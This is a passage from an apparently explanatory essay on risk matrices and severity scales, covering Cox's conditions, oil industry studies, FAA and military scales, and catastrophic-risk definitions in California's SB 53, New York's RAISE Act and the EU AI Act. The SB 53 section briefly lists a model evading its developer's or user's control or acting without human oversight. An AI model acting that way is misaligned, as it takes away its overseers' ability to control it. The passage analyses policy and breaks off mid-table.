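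Cox's two remaining conditions lead to another choice, whether to colour the cell green. *Betweenness* requires that a small increase in both likelihood and severity never takes a hazard straight from green to red. The chemical company's matrix fails this condition. An accident that would kill 9 people is green if its likelihood is just under 1 in 100, but one that would kill 10 is red if its likelihood is just over 1 in 100.

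*Consistent colouring* starts from the idea that hazards with equal expected harm should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal expected harm slope downwards while cell edges are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore applies the condition only to the extreme colours. A cell is red if it contains expected harms as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in a green cell, and green if it contains expected harms as low as those in other green cells and none as high as those in a red cell.

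Cox proved from the three conditions that every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band must be green, and that no cell in the second-lowest band of either can be red. A three-by-three matrix with three colours therefore has only one possible colouring. The top right corner is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one possible colouring. According to Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a five-by-five matrix has two.

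In the three-by-three matrix, the cell for the worst but least likely harms covers likelihoods up to one third. Its expected harms range from zero to one third, while those in the red cell start at two thirds times two thirds, or about 0.44. The cell therefore has to be green. A one in four chance of the worst possible harm has an expected harm of 0.25, yet it is green and counts as acceptable. A hazard with a likelihood and a severity of 0.4 is yellow, although its expected harm is only 0.16. So even the one colouring that meets all of Cox's conditions ranks some hazards in the wrong order.

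Most real matrices have a much narrower lowest band, so their green cells would not include a one in four chance of disaster. But a company that follows Cox's conditions still accepts every hazard in its lowest likelihood band, however severe. If it colours the worst of them red instead, it no longer ranks hazards by expected harm. The company has to choose between these options before it enters any hazards, and learning more about the hazards would not show which choice is right.

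### When the ranking is backwards

Cox's best-known example uses a matrix with two bands on each axis, divided at 0.5. A hazard is high risk if its probability and severity are both above 0.5, low risk if both are below, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose each hazard's severity equals 0.75 minus its probability, so rarer hazards are more severe. A hazard with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 rates medium, and its expected harm is 0.065. A hazard with a probability and severity of 0.375 rates low, but its expected harm is about 0.141, more than twice as much.

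These two hazards are typical of the whole line. Hazards on it with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5 rate low, and their expected harm is at least 0.125. The others rate medium, and their expected harm is below 0.125. So whenever the matrix ranks two of these hazards differently, it puts them in the wrong order, and tossing a coin would do better. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for hazards of this kind.

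As with the two airliners and the Concorde shortcut, changing the acceptable level does not help, because the ranking itself is wrong. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at an expected harm of 0.1, which would allow the first hazard and forbid the second. A company using the matrix can accept only low risks, both low and medium risks, or no risks, and none of these policies gives the same result.

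More severe hazards are often rarer, because safety work has concentrated on the worst ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada, using frequencies from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer (correlation −0.81), but the matrix did not reverse the order of any of them, since the infections it rated medium had higher calculated risks than those it rated low.

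Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after adding four artificial infections, with frequencies and severities taken from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these rated medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real infection, TT virus, rated low with an estimated risk of 10. This shows that realistic numbers can produce reversals, but not how often they do. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend that assessors keep using matrices, provided that they check whether likelihood falls as severity rises and do not base the decision on the matrix alone.

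The same data include a clearer example of *range compression*, Cox's term for giving identical ratings to very different risks. The infections rated low had calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Cox estimates that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The other pairs either share a rating or have ratings that do not show which hazard is worse.

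### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas and colleagues (2013) looked for such faults in matrices that engineers had published. They searched an online library of petroleum engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They discarded the 120 from before 2000 and, from the remaining 407, kept 68 that recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30. This sample is a fair test of what the matrices' advocates considered good practice, but it cannot show how oil companies in general make decisions.

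All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a risk in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than one in a red cell. For instance, a 5% chance of losing $250 million, an expected loss of $12.5 million, would be yellow in such a matrix, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million, an expected loss of $11.25 million, would be red. One cause is that the top severity band has no upper limit. In a matrix from the drilling industry, "catastrophic" meant any loss above $20 million, so a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout, would get the same severity rating as a loss of just over $20 million.

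Many companies also number the bands and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Some number upwards, so that a high score means a high risk, and others number downwards, so that a low score does. Of the 30 papers, 25 numbered upwards and 5 downwards. Thomas and colleagues found that the direction of numbering changed the priorities in a published example about drilling. The table uses the single value they assumed for each loss.

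| Outcome | Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Score, numbering upwards | Score, numbering downwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | $3 million | 40% | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first priority) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | $12.5 million | 10% | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | $50 million | 5% | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

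The more common upward numbering ranks the risks in exactly the reverse order of their expected loss and puts blowouts last, while downward numbering puts them first.

The priorities were just as sensitive to the edges of the bands. Thomas and colleagues redrew the likelihood bands so that each band's upper edge was a fixed multiple of its lower edge, then varied the multiple. With upward numbering and a multiple of 2.15, the well-control problem ranked first. At 2.20 it ranked last, and the other two outcomes tied. At 2.25 the loss of drilling fluid ranked first and the blowout last. Nobody could claim to know that 2.15 is a better multiple than 2.25, and the edges differed widely between papers. One paper defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another as more than once in ten years.

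Choosing between upward and downward numbering has the effect of a value judgment, because it determines whether a company first protects itself against a frequent moderate loss or a rare disaster. The choice itself is hard to call a value judgment, since it is arbitrary and hardly anyone would defend either direction on moral grounds.

Krisper collected 24 problems with risk matrices and similar scoring methods and sorted them by the stage at which they arise: choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results, and making decisions. Many of these problems come from the numbers used to label the bands. A band numbered 4 is higher than a band numbered 2, but not necessarily twice as high, so multiplying band numbers has no definite meaning.

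In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4, even though it leaks 200 litres a year and the car leaks 26. (Krisper puts the car's figure at about 100, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.) If the assessor rounded the plane's frequency up to "monthly" instead of down to "yearly", the plane would score 8 and rank above the car.

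Such choices can change how much work it takes to develop a product. Krisper describes how ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, adds up scores for a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability. A total of 6 or less puts the hazard in the lowest class, and each further point raises it by one class, up to the strictest at 10. According to Krisper, moving from the strictest class to the next one down can halve the development work. An assessor can measure exposure either by how often a driver meets a situation or by how much driving time it takes up, and the choice can change the score.

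Krisper wants assessors to replace matrices with estimates in real units, such as money, along with the uncertainty in each. He admits that this would not solve every problem on his list. An assessor can still overlook a factor, and a company still has to choose how much risk to tolerate. But the company would state that choice as, for example, the amount of money it is willing to lose with a probability of 10%, which a reader can understand without knowing how someone coloured the matrix.

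### Two official matrices

Public bodies' matrices also depart from Cox's rules, sometimes for understandable reasons. The UK Met Office decides on weather warnings with a matrix of likelihood against impact. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found that some cells in its lowest likelihood row are yellow, whereas Cox's three conditions together require the whole row to be green. Weak consistency alone would allow yellow there. The yellow cells reflect a policy of warning people about severe weather even when it is unlikely. An earlier description of the system defined the lowest band as any probability below 20%, with no lower limit above zero. Read literally, the matrix would require a permanent yellow warning, because there is always some chance of severe weather. In practice, forecasters apply an unwritten minimum and issue a warning only if the likelihood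 is more than negligible.

The other example is VMIA's *Risk matrix*, a five-by-five template from the public insurer of the Australian state of Victoria. It gives a "medium" rating to events with insignificant consequences if they are likely or almost certain. Cox's conditions would require the lowest rating for both. A medium risk goes to the organisation's executives, while a low one stays with the business unit or program. Whoever drew the matrix made this decision for every organisation that adopts it. The decision may still be sensible. Cox's proof does not apply to "insignificant" harms if they are never close to zero, and small harms that happen constantly may deserve a manager's attention.

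### The case for matrices

Practitioners mostly defend matrices as an aid to discussion. Talbot (2018), who conducts security risk assessments, credits them with keeping workshops on track, giving priorities some consistency and presenting complicated information concisely. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, answers the critics directly. He argues that they chose badly designed matrices and examined them without the threat assessments, historical data and modelling that a competent assessor would also use. He objects that "blowout" in the drilling example is an event with many possible causes and consequences, so no method could assess it as a single risk. Hardly anyone uses two-by-two matrices like the one in Cox's example, he adds, and a list of 20 or 30 risks does not need fine distinctions. (His article also promotes software for customising matrices.)

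Talbot's most important argument is that a company should allocate resources based on its evaluation of each risk, not on the risk's colour in the matrix. Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, this evaluation is a separate step after analysis. If a company really works this way, its colours are not acceptance criteria, and a badly coloured cell does little damage. But Thomas and colleagues report that most companies have a policy of treating every red outcome as unacceptable, and Talbot's defence does not cover those companies.

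Thomas and colleagues examined six papers with enough data and found that 83% of the likelihood scores avoided the extremes, which they attribute to people's reluctance to choose extreme values. Talbot replies that most risks belong in the middle of the matrix, because a company with likely and disastrous risks would soon fail, and nobody bothers to record unlikely and trivial ones. This is plausible, but it means that most risks fall where Cox's conditions guarantee least, since weak consistency doesn't cover yellow cells.

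Better design can help people read a matrix. Researchers at the University of Cambridge noticed that the bands usually widen by a constant factor, such as five, while the labels run from 1 to 5. They designed a matrix with labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 and cells that grow larger towards the top right. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested these features in two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). Participants answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood risks a council had reduced more.

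The new labels made a larger difference than the new shape. In the second experiment, people who saw the new labels answered 10.4 questions correctly on average, against 7.6 for people who saw the labels 1 to 5. The new shape gave a small advantage over plain text in the first experiment, but no significant advantage over an ordinary matrix in the second. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet about the research by Sutherland and Protopopescu, compares scores of 11 out of 18 for the complete redesign and 7 for a standard matrix. Most of that gap comes from the labels, since people using an ordinary matrix with the new labels also scored almost 11 when the explanations were printed along its axes. The UK government used the new shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

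The leaflet also advises against using colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them, because participants tended to prefer measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. The evidence for this is weaker, since a passage from the colour study, quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, reports that the effect did not appear consistently. Another reason to leave out the colours is that a matrix without them only displays estimates, so a company that uses one has to write its acceptance criteria somewhere else, where people can see and dispute them.

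Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, keep the colours but derive them openly. Their framework requires that a warning level never falls when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe. Separate severity bands can break this rule. Suppose a service issues a yellow warning when the chance of moderate rain reaches 10%, and has separate bands for severe and extreme rain. A forecast of 9% for each of the three bands produces no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%, while a forecast of 11% for moderate rain and zero for the others does produce one. Taggart and Wilke solve this by defining the bands as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". Forecasters give a likelihood for each band, and the service issues the highest warning that any of these likelihoods triggers.

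They calculate the edges of the likelihood bands from how bad each error would be, using the same formula that sets the limit for Rudner's drug and belt buckles. In their invented example of a riverside town, residents consider a missed flood and a false alarm equally bad when the flood would only block a causeway, so the threshold is 50%. To them, missing a flood that would close the primary school is three times as bad as a false alarm, which gives 25%, and missing one that would breach the levee is four times as bad, which gives 20%. The thresholds still depend on a value judgment, but the residents make it, and anyone who disagrees can argue about whether a missed breach is only four times as bad as a false alarm.

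Taggart and Wilke, like Cox, assign the lowest level to the entire bottom row. They can still allow for rare disasters by lowering the row's upper probability limit, so that only extremely unlikely disasters fall in it. This works for weather warnings because forecasters can learn from frequent events how reliable their probabilities are.

AI developers rarely have such a record. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett nevertheless suggested ten techniques from other industries to AI companies, including matrices as one of two for evaluating a risk once a company has analysed it. Most frontier developers have since published a different kind of criteria, the capability thresholds that Ziosi and colleagues describe. A developer that adopted a matrix would have to choose a colour for the cell for very unlikely catastrophes, and Cox's conditions would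 require green.

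## Severity categories and the harms they treat as equal

The chemical company's matrix measured severity only in deaths. Most real scales also cover injuries, lost equipment and damage to the environment. Whoever writes such a scale must decide which harms count, where each band begins and ends, and which different harms share a band. Assessors who later use the scale mostly work with the band's name, so they treat all the harms in a band alike.

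### A civilian scale and a military one

The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), an order to the agency's own offices, sorts the effects of accidents into five bands. An accident falls into a band if it has any one of the effects listed for that band. "Hull loss" means a destroyed aircraft, or one not worth repairing.

| Band | Effects on people | Effects on aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | "3 or more fatalities" | "Manned aircraft hull loss with at least 1 fatality" |
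| Hazardous | "1-2 fatalities without manned aircraft hull loss", or "3 or more serious injuries" | "Manned aircraft hull loss without fatalities" |
| Major | "1-2 serious injuries", or "3 or more minor injuries" | "Substantial damage to manned aircraft", or the loss of a drone of at least 55 pounds |
| Minor | "1-2 minor injuries" | "Minor damage to manned aircraft", or substantial damage to such a drone |
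| Minimal | "Negligible safety effect" | |

The FAA counts only unintentional effects, and it leaves out commercial space flight, including the crews. It intends every possible effect to fall into exactly one severity band, but the bands are defined only in terms of people and aircraft. If a crash started a forest fire and hurt nobody, its severity would depend on the damage to the aircraft, not on the fire.

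In this table, an outcome with two deaths is hazardous and one with three is catastrophic. The FAA used accident data to place the colours in the accompanying matrices, but accident data cannot show that the third death matters more than the second.

The FAA puts the loss of an aircraft with nobody killed in the same band as one or two deaths. Suppose each death scores one point and each lost aircraft scores a fixed number of points. For the scores to match the FAA's bands, one death plus a lost aircraft must score more than two deaths alone, so the aircraft must be worth more than one point. A lost aircraft with nobody killed must score less than three deaths, so it must be worth less than three points. The bands therefore fit a rule that counts an aircraft as about two deaths, whether it is a two-seat trainer or an airliner. A likely reason is that an accident that destroys an aircraft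 could easily have killed everyone aboard. If so, the FAA is comparing deaths with a narrow escape rather than with the price of an aircraft, but it still had to decide how much a narrow escape should count.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) suggests a similar scale for weapons and other military systems. Its catastrophic band covers "death, permanent total disability, loss exceeding $1M" and "irreversible severe environmental damage that violates law or regulation". Environmental damage is therefore catastrophic only if it is illegal, and one death is in the same band as a loss of slightly more than $1 million. The next edition, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), raises the dollar values and starts the catastrophic band at $10 million.

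A band that starts at one death or $10 million implies an exchange rate of $10 million per death. This rate rose tenfold between the two editions, while consumer prices in the United States rose by about a third. As a result, losses between $1 million and $10 million dropped out of the top band, but deaths stayed in it.

### The catastrophic threshold in California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report on their assessments of it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

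- more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or
- property worth over $1 billion is damaged or lost.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

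A billion dollars divided by 51 people, the smallest qualifying number, is about $19.6 million per person. The law does not distinguish between deaths and serious injuries, so 51 serious injuries count as much as 51 deaths, even if everyone injured recovers.

The definition also determines which harms count. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, points out that the law concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value does not count, however large, and neither does harm from lawful federal government activity. The act also contains two lists of "critical safety incidents". Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results only in damage to property is a critical safety incident under the provisions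 that protect whistleblowers, but not under those that require developers to report incidents.

New York has adopted almost the same definition as California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, matches California's law on the 50 people, the billion dollars, the single incident, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusion of share prices. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amending bill on 27 March 2026, with enforcement to begin on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor had threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, and that the compromise replaced much of the text.

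The two states differ in how they could revise the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but "catastrophic risk" is not on the list. In New York, the office that administers the act must publish a yearly report from 2028 recommending any updates to the act, which could include changes to the definition of catastrophic risk.

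| Text | Harm to people | Loss | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882D, top band | 1 death | Over $1 million | $1 million per death |
| MIL-STD-882E, top band | 1 death | $10 million or more | $10 million per death |
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | $10 million per person |
| SB 53 as enacted, and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | $20 million per person |

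The third row comes from a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. In a later analysis for the Assembly, the number of people is lower, at 50, but the amount is still a billion dollars.

### Whether a trigger is a price

A legislator could object that these ratios mean nothing. SB 53 determines when a developer must assess and report a risk, and legislators could vote for it without believing that $20 million makes up for a death. Similarly, a building code might require sprinklers in any building with more than 100 residents or more than 5,000 square metres of floor, but this wouldn't imply that a resident is worth 50 square metres.

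The history of the numbers supports this objection. If they put a price on a life, California's legislators would have doubled that price when they amended a bill. The Department of Defense also advised varying the dollar values in MIL-STD-882D with the size of the system, which would make no sense if they measured the value of a life.

The thresholds also don't work like prices when harms occur together. Suppose an AI model could carry out a cyberattack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. At $20 million per death, the total harm is $1.7 billion, but the risk is not catastrophic under SB 53 because neither the deaths nor the property damage exceeds its own limit. In the FAA's table, the two kinds of harm do reinforce each other, since one death becomes catastrophic if the aircraft is also lost.

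But a trigger can still have the same effect as putting a price on lives. A developer might find two ways its model could carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. One could disable hospital equipment and kill up to 45 people. The other could destroy $1.2 billion of data and hurt nobody. Only the second is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A developer that did only what the law requires would assess the second and could ignore the first, just as it would if it valued each of the 45 lives at $20 million.

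The effect of putting deaths and property damage in the same category depends on how the category is used afterward. In California, a developer that has identified a catastrophic risk still has to decide what to do about it, and can treat a threat to life as more serious than a threat to property. MIL-STD-882D offers program managers a much stricter example of a safety requirement: "No hazards assigned a Catastrophic mishap severity are acceptable." Under that rule, a hazard that could kill someone and one that could cost $1.1 million are both unacceptable, and the difference between them has no further effect. The objection is right that the ratio does not reveal what the drafters thought a life was worth, but this does not show that the choice of ratio is neutral. Where the rest of the method uses only the severity category, the ratio has the same effect as a price on life.

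### The open-ended top band

The top band in each of these scales has a lower limit but no upper limit. Under SB 53, an incident that seriously injures 51 people is in the same class as one that kills everyone on Earth, about 160 million times as many people. The range is much smaller in aviation. The FAA's top band includes both an accident that kills three people and one that kills 500, but the size of aircraft means that few accidents could be much worse than that.

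In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an incident that kills 100 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one that kills 100 million. The developer can afford only one of two safeguards.

| | Catastrophic incidents prevented per year | Expected deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard against the smaller incident | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Safeguard against the larger incident | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

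The first safeguard is ten times as good if the developer counts catastrophic incidents, but the second is 100,000 times as good if it counts deaths. Lowering the acceptable number of catastrophic incidents would not correct this, since the first safeguard would still reduce that number fastest.

A law that only requires disclosure may not need an upper limit, because any incident above the threshold is worth reporting. SB 53 also lets developers set their own "multiple-tiered thresholds", so they decide whether to distinguish a hundred deaths from a hundred million.

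Some AI researchers have divided the top of the scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by scope, from harm to individuals up to the permanent derailing of civilisation, and describes severity separately. Its examples of harm to individuals include self-driving car crashes and biased decisions about jobs and loans. Both have the same scope, but on the paper's severity scale, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a fatal crash is "crushing" and a refused loan might be only "endurable".

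*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) combines scope and severity in six levels, each with a minimum dollar amount of damage and examples of environmental damage.

| Level | Damage of at least | Environmental example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | Local chemical spill that affects a water supply |
| 2 | $200 million | Major oil spill in a sensitive marine environment |
| 3 | $7 billion | Major industrial accident with widespread effects |
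| 4 | $40 billion | Rapid collapse of an ice sheet, speeding up sea level rise |
| 5 | $35 trillion | Tipping point for runaway climate change |
| 6 | $400 trillion | Collapse of the global ecosystem |

A billion-dollar loss, which California classes as catastrophic, falls in level 2 here, the second mildest of six. Having more levels also means choosing more boundaries. Level 3's upper limit is less than six times its lower limit, while level 4's is 875 times its lower limit. Because every level includes both financial loss and environmental harm, the scale puts the collapse of an ice sheet in the same level as a $40 billion loss.

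### What "a single incident" leaves out

Suppose that an AI agent, without human oversight, defrauds a million people of $2,000 each over the course of a year. The total loss is $2 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the list of conduct in California's SB 53. The risk is catastrophic if the whole campaign counts as one incident, because the loss is then twice the $1 billion threshold, but not if each fraud is a separate incident, because the largest loss is then $2,000. SB 53 does not define "incident", so the classification depends on how someone groups the frauds.

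Automated decisions often cause harm that is spread across many separate cases. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which wrongly identified thousands of families as cheating on childcare benefits. The families lost money and suffered unequal treatment. The system was not a frontier model, and wrongful accusation is not on California's list. Even if the system had been a frontier model and the list had included wrongful accusation, thousands of decisions about separate households would be hard to describe as a single incident.

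There are reasons to single out sudden events. A disaster that injures thousands of people in a day can overwhelm hospitals and leaves no time to switch the system off, whereas officials can notice a pattern of smaller harms and stop it. Other laws also deal with fraud and discrimination. These are arguments about which harms deserve special attention, though, and a family that loses its home gains nothing from having lost it separately. (How a method should add up small harms is a further question.)

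### Discrimination, manipulation and the environment beside death

California left discrimination out of its definition. Researchers who include it have to decide how bad it is compared with death. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adapted the scale in MIL-STD-882E to general-purpose AI. The top band, "catastrophic", contains death, permanent total disability and irreversible significant environmental damage. The next band, "critical", contains incitement, manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm.

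One of Khlaaf's examples shows how an assessor's description of a harm can affect its severity band. Software for detecting skin cancer was trained on data that omitted or underrepresented some groups, so it is more likely to mistake a cancer for something benign when the patient is not white. Khlaaf's template rates this hazard as critical. But a missed skin cancer can kill, so an assessor who described the hazard as a risk of death would have to put it in the top band.

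More recent scales give each kind of harm its own column and align the severity levels across columns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The study describes five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm. Level 3, "substantial", includes the following harms:

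| Kind of harm | Level 3 |
|---|---|
| Physical | 1 to 99 casualties |
| Property or financial | $1 million to $100 million |
| Environmental | Up to severe damage to an ecosystem, such as endangering a species |
| Unequal treatment | "Widespread to institutionalized discrimination" |
| Civil rights | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands of people |
| Democracy | Systematic voter suppression and the undermining of institutions |
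| Privacy | Exposure of identifiable data about up to 1 million people |

The edges of the first two rows imply a rate of about $1 million per casualty, a twentieth of California's rate. Within the band, the rate can range from about $10,000 to $100 million per casualty, because 99 casualties rank equal to a loss of $1 million and one casualty ranks equal to a loss of $100 million.

The Delphi scale also separates the two outcomes that California treats as equal. An incident with 60 casualties is at level 3, while a billion dollars of property damage is ten times the upper limit of level 3 and must be at a higher level. Someone who used the scale to decide which risks are catastrophic would therefore rank the property damage as more severe than the 60 casualties. This difference reflects a value judgment, not a factual mistake by the study's designers or California's legislators.

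An organisation that has to choose between reducing discrimination and reducing deaths will compare the two, even if putting them on one scale may seem crude. California leaves discrimination out of catastrophic risk, which gives it a weight of zero for the purpose of the law. The draft European standard prEN 18228 counts interference with rights as a harm. A model that discriminated against a million job applicants could therefore be harmful under the European draft but pose no catastrophic risk under California's law.

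### Harms to rights that have no unit

Comparing injuries with losses is difficult enough, but at least an assessor can count people and money. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, examine the harder case of fundamental rights. They give three reasons why harm to rights is difficult to measure:

- Many rights are intangible. When someone monitors a person without consent, the harm may be a loss of control or a fear of future misuse, which leaves no visible evidence.
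- The harm depends on who judges it. A house may be worth more to its owner than to the market.
- One system can affect millions of people, and an assessor would have to trace what happened to each of them.

The larger problem is that these harms have no common unit. Money can measure harm to the right to property or the freedom to run a business, but Gasiola and colleagues consider it unsuited to freedom of expression, democracy and the rule of law. They report that the European Commission assessed the likely impact of the AI Act and concluded that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

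Courts sometimes attach a sum to a violation. In one case cited by Gasiola and colleagues, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. A million such awards would total €400 million. The Delphi scale puts a privacy breach affecting a million people at the same level as a loss of at most $100 million, less than a quarter of that amount. Damages in a single case are weak evidence of what a violation is worth in general, but they show how much two reasonable ways of setting the rate can differ.

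Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences with rights instead of pricing them. A court decision that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, for example, reveals part of the ranking, and many such decisions could fill in the rest. Vei and colleagues take a similar approach to incidents that have already happened. They argue that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary, and cite a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often rated the same incident differently. Their method uses only the order of the severity levels to measure how concentrated each type of harm is in particular levels. In their data, political and physical harms were the most concentrated. The ranking of harms stayed stable when they changed the order of severity or added noise to the ratings, so at least some conclusions do not depend on the exact scale.

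*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) applies the same caution to MIT incident data, which rate each incident from 0 to 5 on the ten kinds of harm that the Delphi study uses. Like the band numbers in a risk matrix, these ratings only rank severity, so the calculation relies on the number of incidents at each level.

Ranking harms avoids false precision, but some decisions require an exchange rate between them. An assessor who knows that a death is worse than a serious breach of privacy, but not how much worse, cannot tell whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death is worse than a near-certain breach affecting a million people. The AI Act leaves much of this assessment to the companies that provide or deploy AI systems, and their obligations are lighter if they conclude that the risk is low. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this could lead to "risk hacking", in which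 a company chooses whichever way of measuring risk gives its system the lower classification.

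## Combining probability with severity and adding risks together

The EU's AI Act, like most product safety standards, defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but does not specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the European Commission has never presented a specific method for calculating risk, from its first assessment of the Act's likely impact to its recent guidelines. The result matters because the Act prohibits AI systems with unacceptable risk, imposes requirements on high-risk systems and leaves most others alone.

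### What "combination" can mean

Gasiola and colleagues describe three ways to read the word. Let P be the yearly probability of a harmful event and s its severity. A regulator could then call a system high-risk under any of these rules:

- Expected harm: multiply P by s for each event, add up the results, and check whether the total exceeds a limit T. In symbols, Σ P × s > T.
- Severity first: ignore every event whose severity is below a threshold s₀, then apply the limit T to the rest.
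- Probability first: ignore every event whose probability is below a threshold p₀, then apply the limit T to the rest.

In this invented example, one AI system helps run a city's water treatment and another controls warehouse robots. The limit T is 0.5 expected deaths a year, s₀ is 100 deaths and p₀ is 1 in 100.

| | Water treatment | Warehouse robots |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an accident per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
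| Deaths in the accident | 10,000 | 2 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm | High risk | High risk |
| Severity first | High risk | Not high risk |
| Probability first | Not high risk | High risk |

The evidence and the limit T are the same throughout. A severity-first regulator would ignore the robots even if she tightened T to zero. To include them, she would have to lower s₀, which is part of the method.

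Starting with severity has practical advantages. Estimating a probability can require running many tests or searching billions of records, so a regulator with a small budget might do it only for the worst harms. Some events, such as the use of an AI system to create a biological weapon, are too rare or too new for anyone to measure their probability.

### The case for putting severity first

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act itself puts severity first. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, regardless of how probable harm is. Its list of high-risk uses includes only those that could have severe effects. Probability is considered at the next step, when a provider whose system is on the list can avoid the high-risk class by showing that the system poses no significant risk.

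They also object that a terrible harm would count as a minimal risk if its probability were small enough, because its expected harm would be low. Putting severity first does not solve this problem if the next step still compares expected harm with a limit. If the chance of the water treatment accident were 1 in 10 million, the expected harm would be 0.001 deaths a year, and the system would not be classed as high-risk under any of the three rules in the example.

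The ban on biometric identification is weaker evidence for Gasiola and colleagues' reading than it first appears. A camera that identifies passers-by interferes with the privacy of everyone it scans, so that harm is almost certain, and a regulator who used expected harm might ban it too. Other parts of the Act do include probability. For example, it prohibits systems that exploit vulnerable people only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues treat this as a secondary test, applied after severity is assessed.

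They prefer a reading that combines severity first with a balancing exercise. The assessor considers the expected harm without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the harm, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The assessor then puts the system in the lowest class that keeps the balanced risk acceptable. They cite the Act's ban on software that infers employees' emotions at work, which has an exception for medical or safety reasons. This reading may describe the law well, but it no longer separates the method from the acceptable level of risk, because a system's benefits help determine its risk class.

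Providers can also use probability estimates in several ways for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 conversations and sees no harm. Some statisticians would estimate the probability of harm as zero, and a provider that adopts this view has a reason to collect as little data as possible. An analyst who used the upper end of a 95% confidence range would estimate about 3 in 1,000. If the acceptable level were 1 in 1,000, the system would pass under the first estimate and fail under the second. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. As with the competing cancer models, the regulator would then need a rule for estimates that disagree.

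### Per conversation or per year

A probability refers to some event, and the choice of event can change the number greatly. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 40% chance of rain. This could mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that rain will fall for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

Suppose that 100 million people each have ten conversations a day with an AI model, for a total of a billion, and that the model seriously harms someone in one of every 100 million conversations.

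| Unit of counting | Risk |
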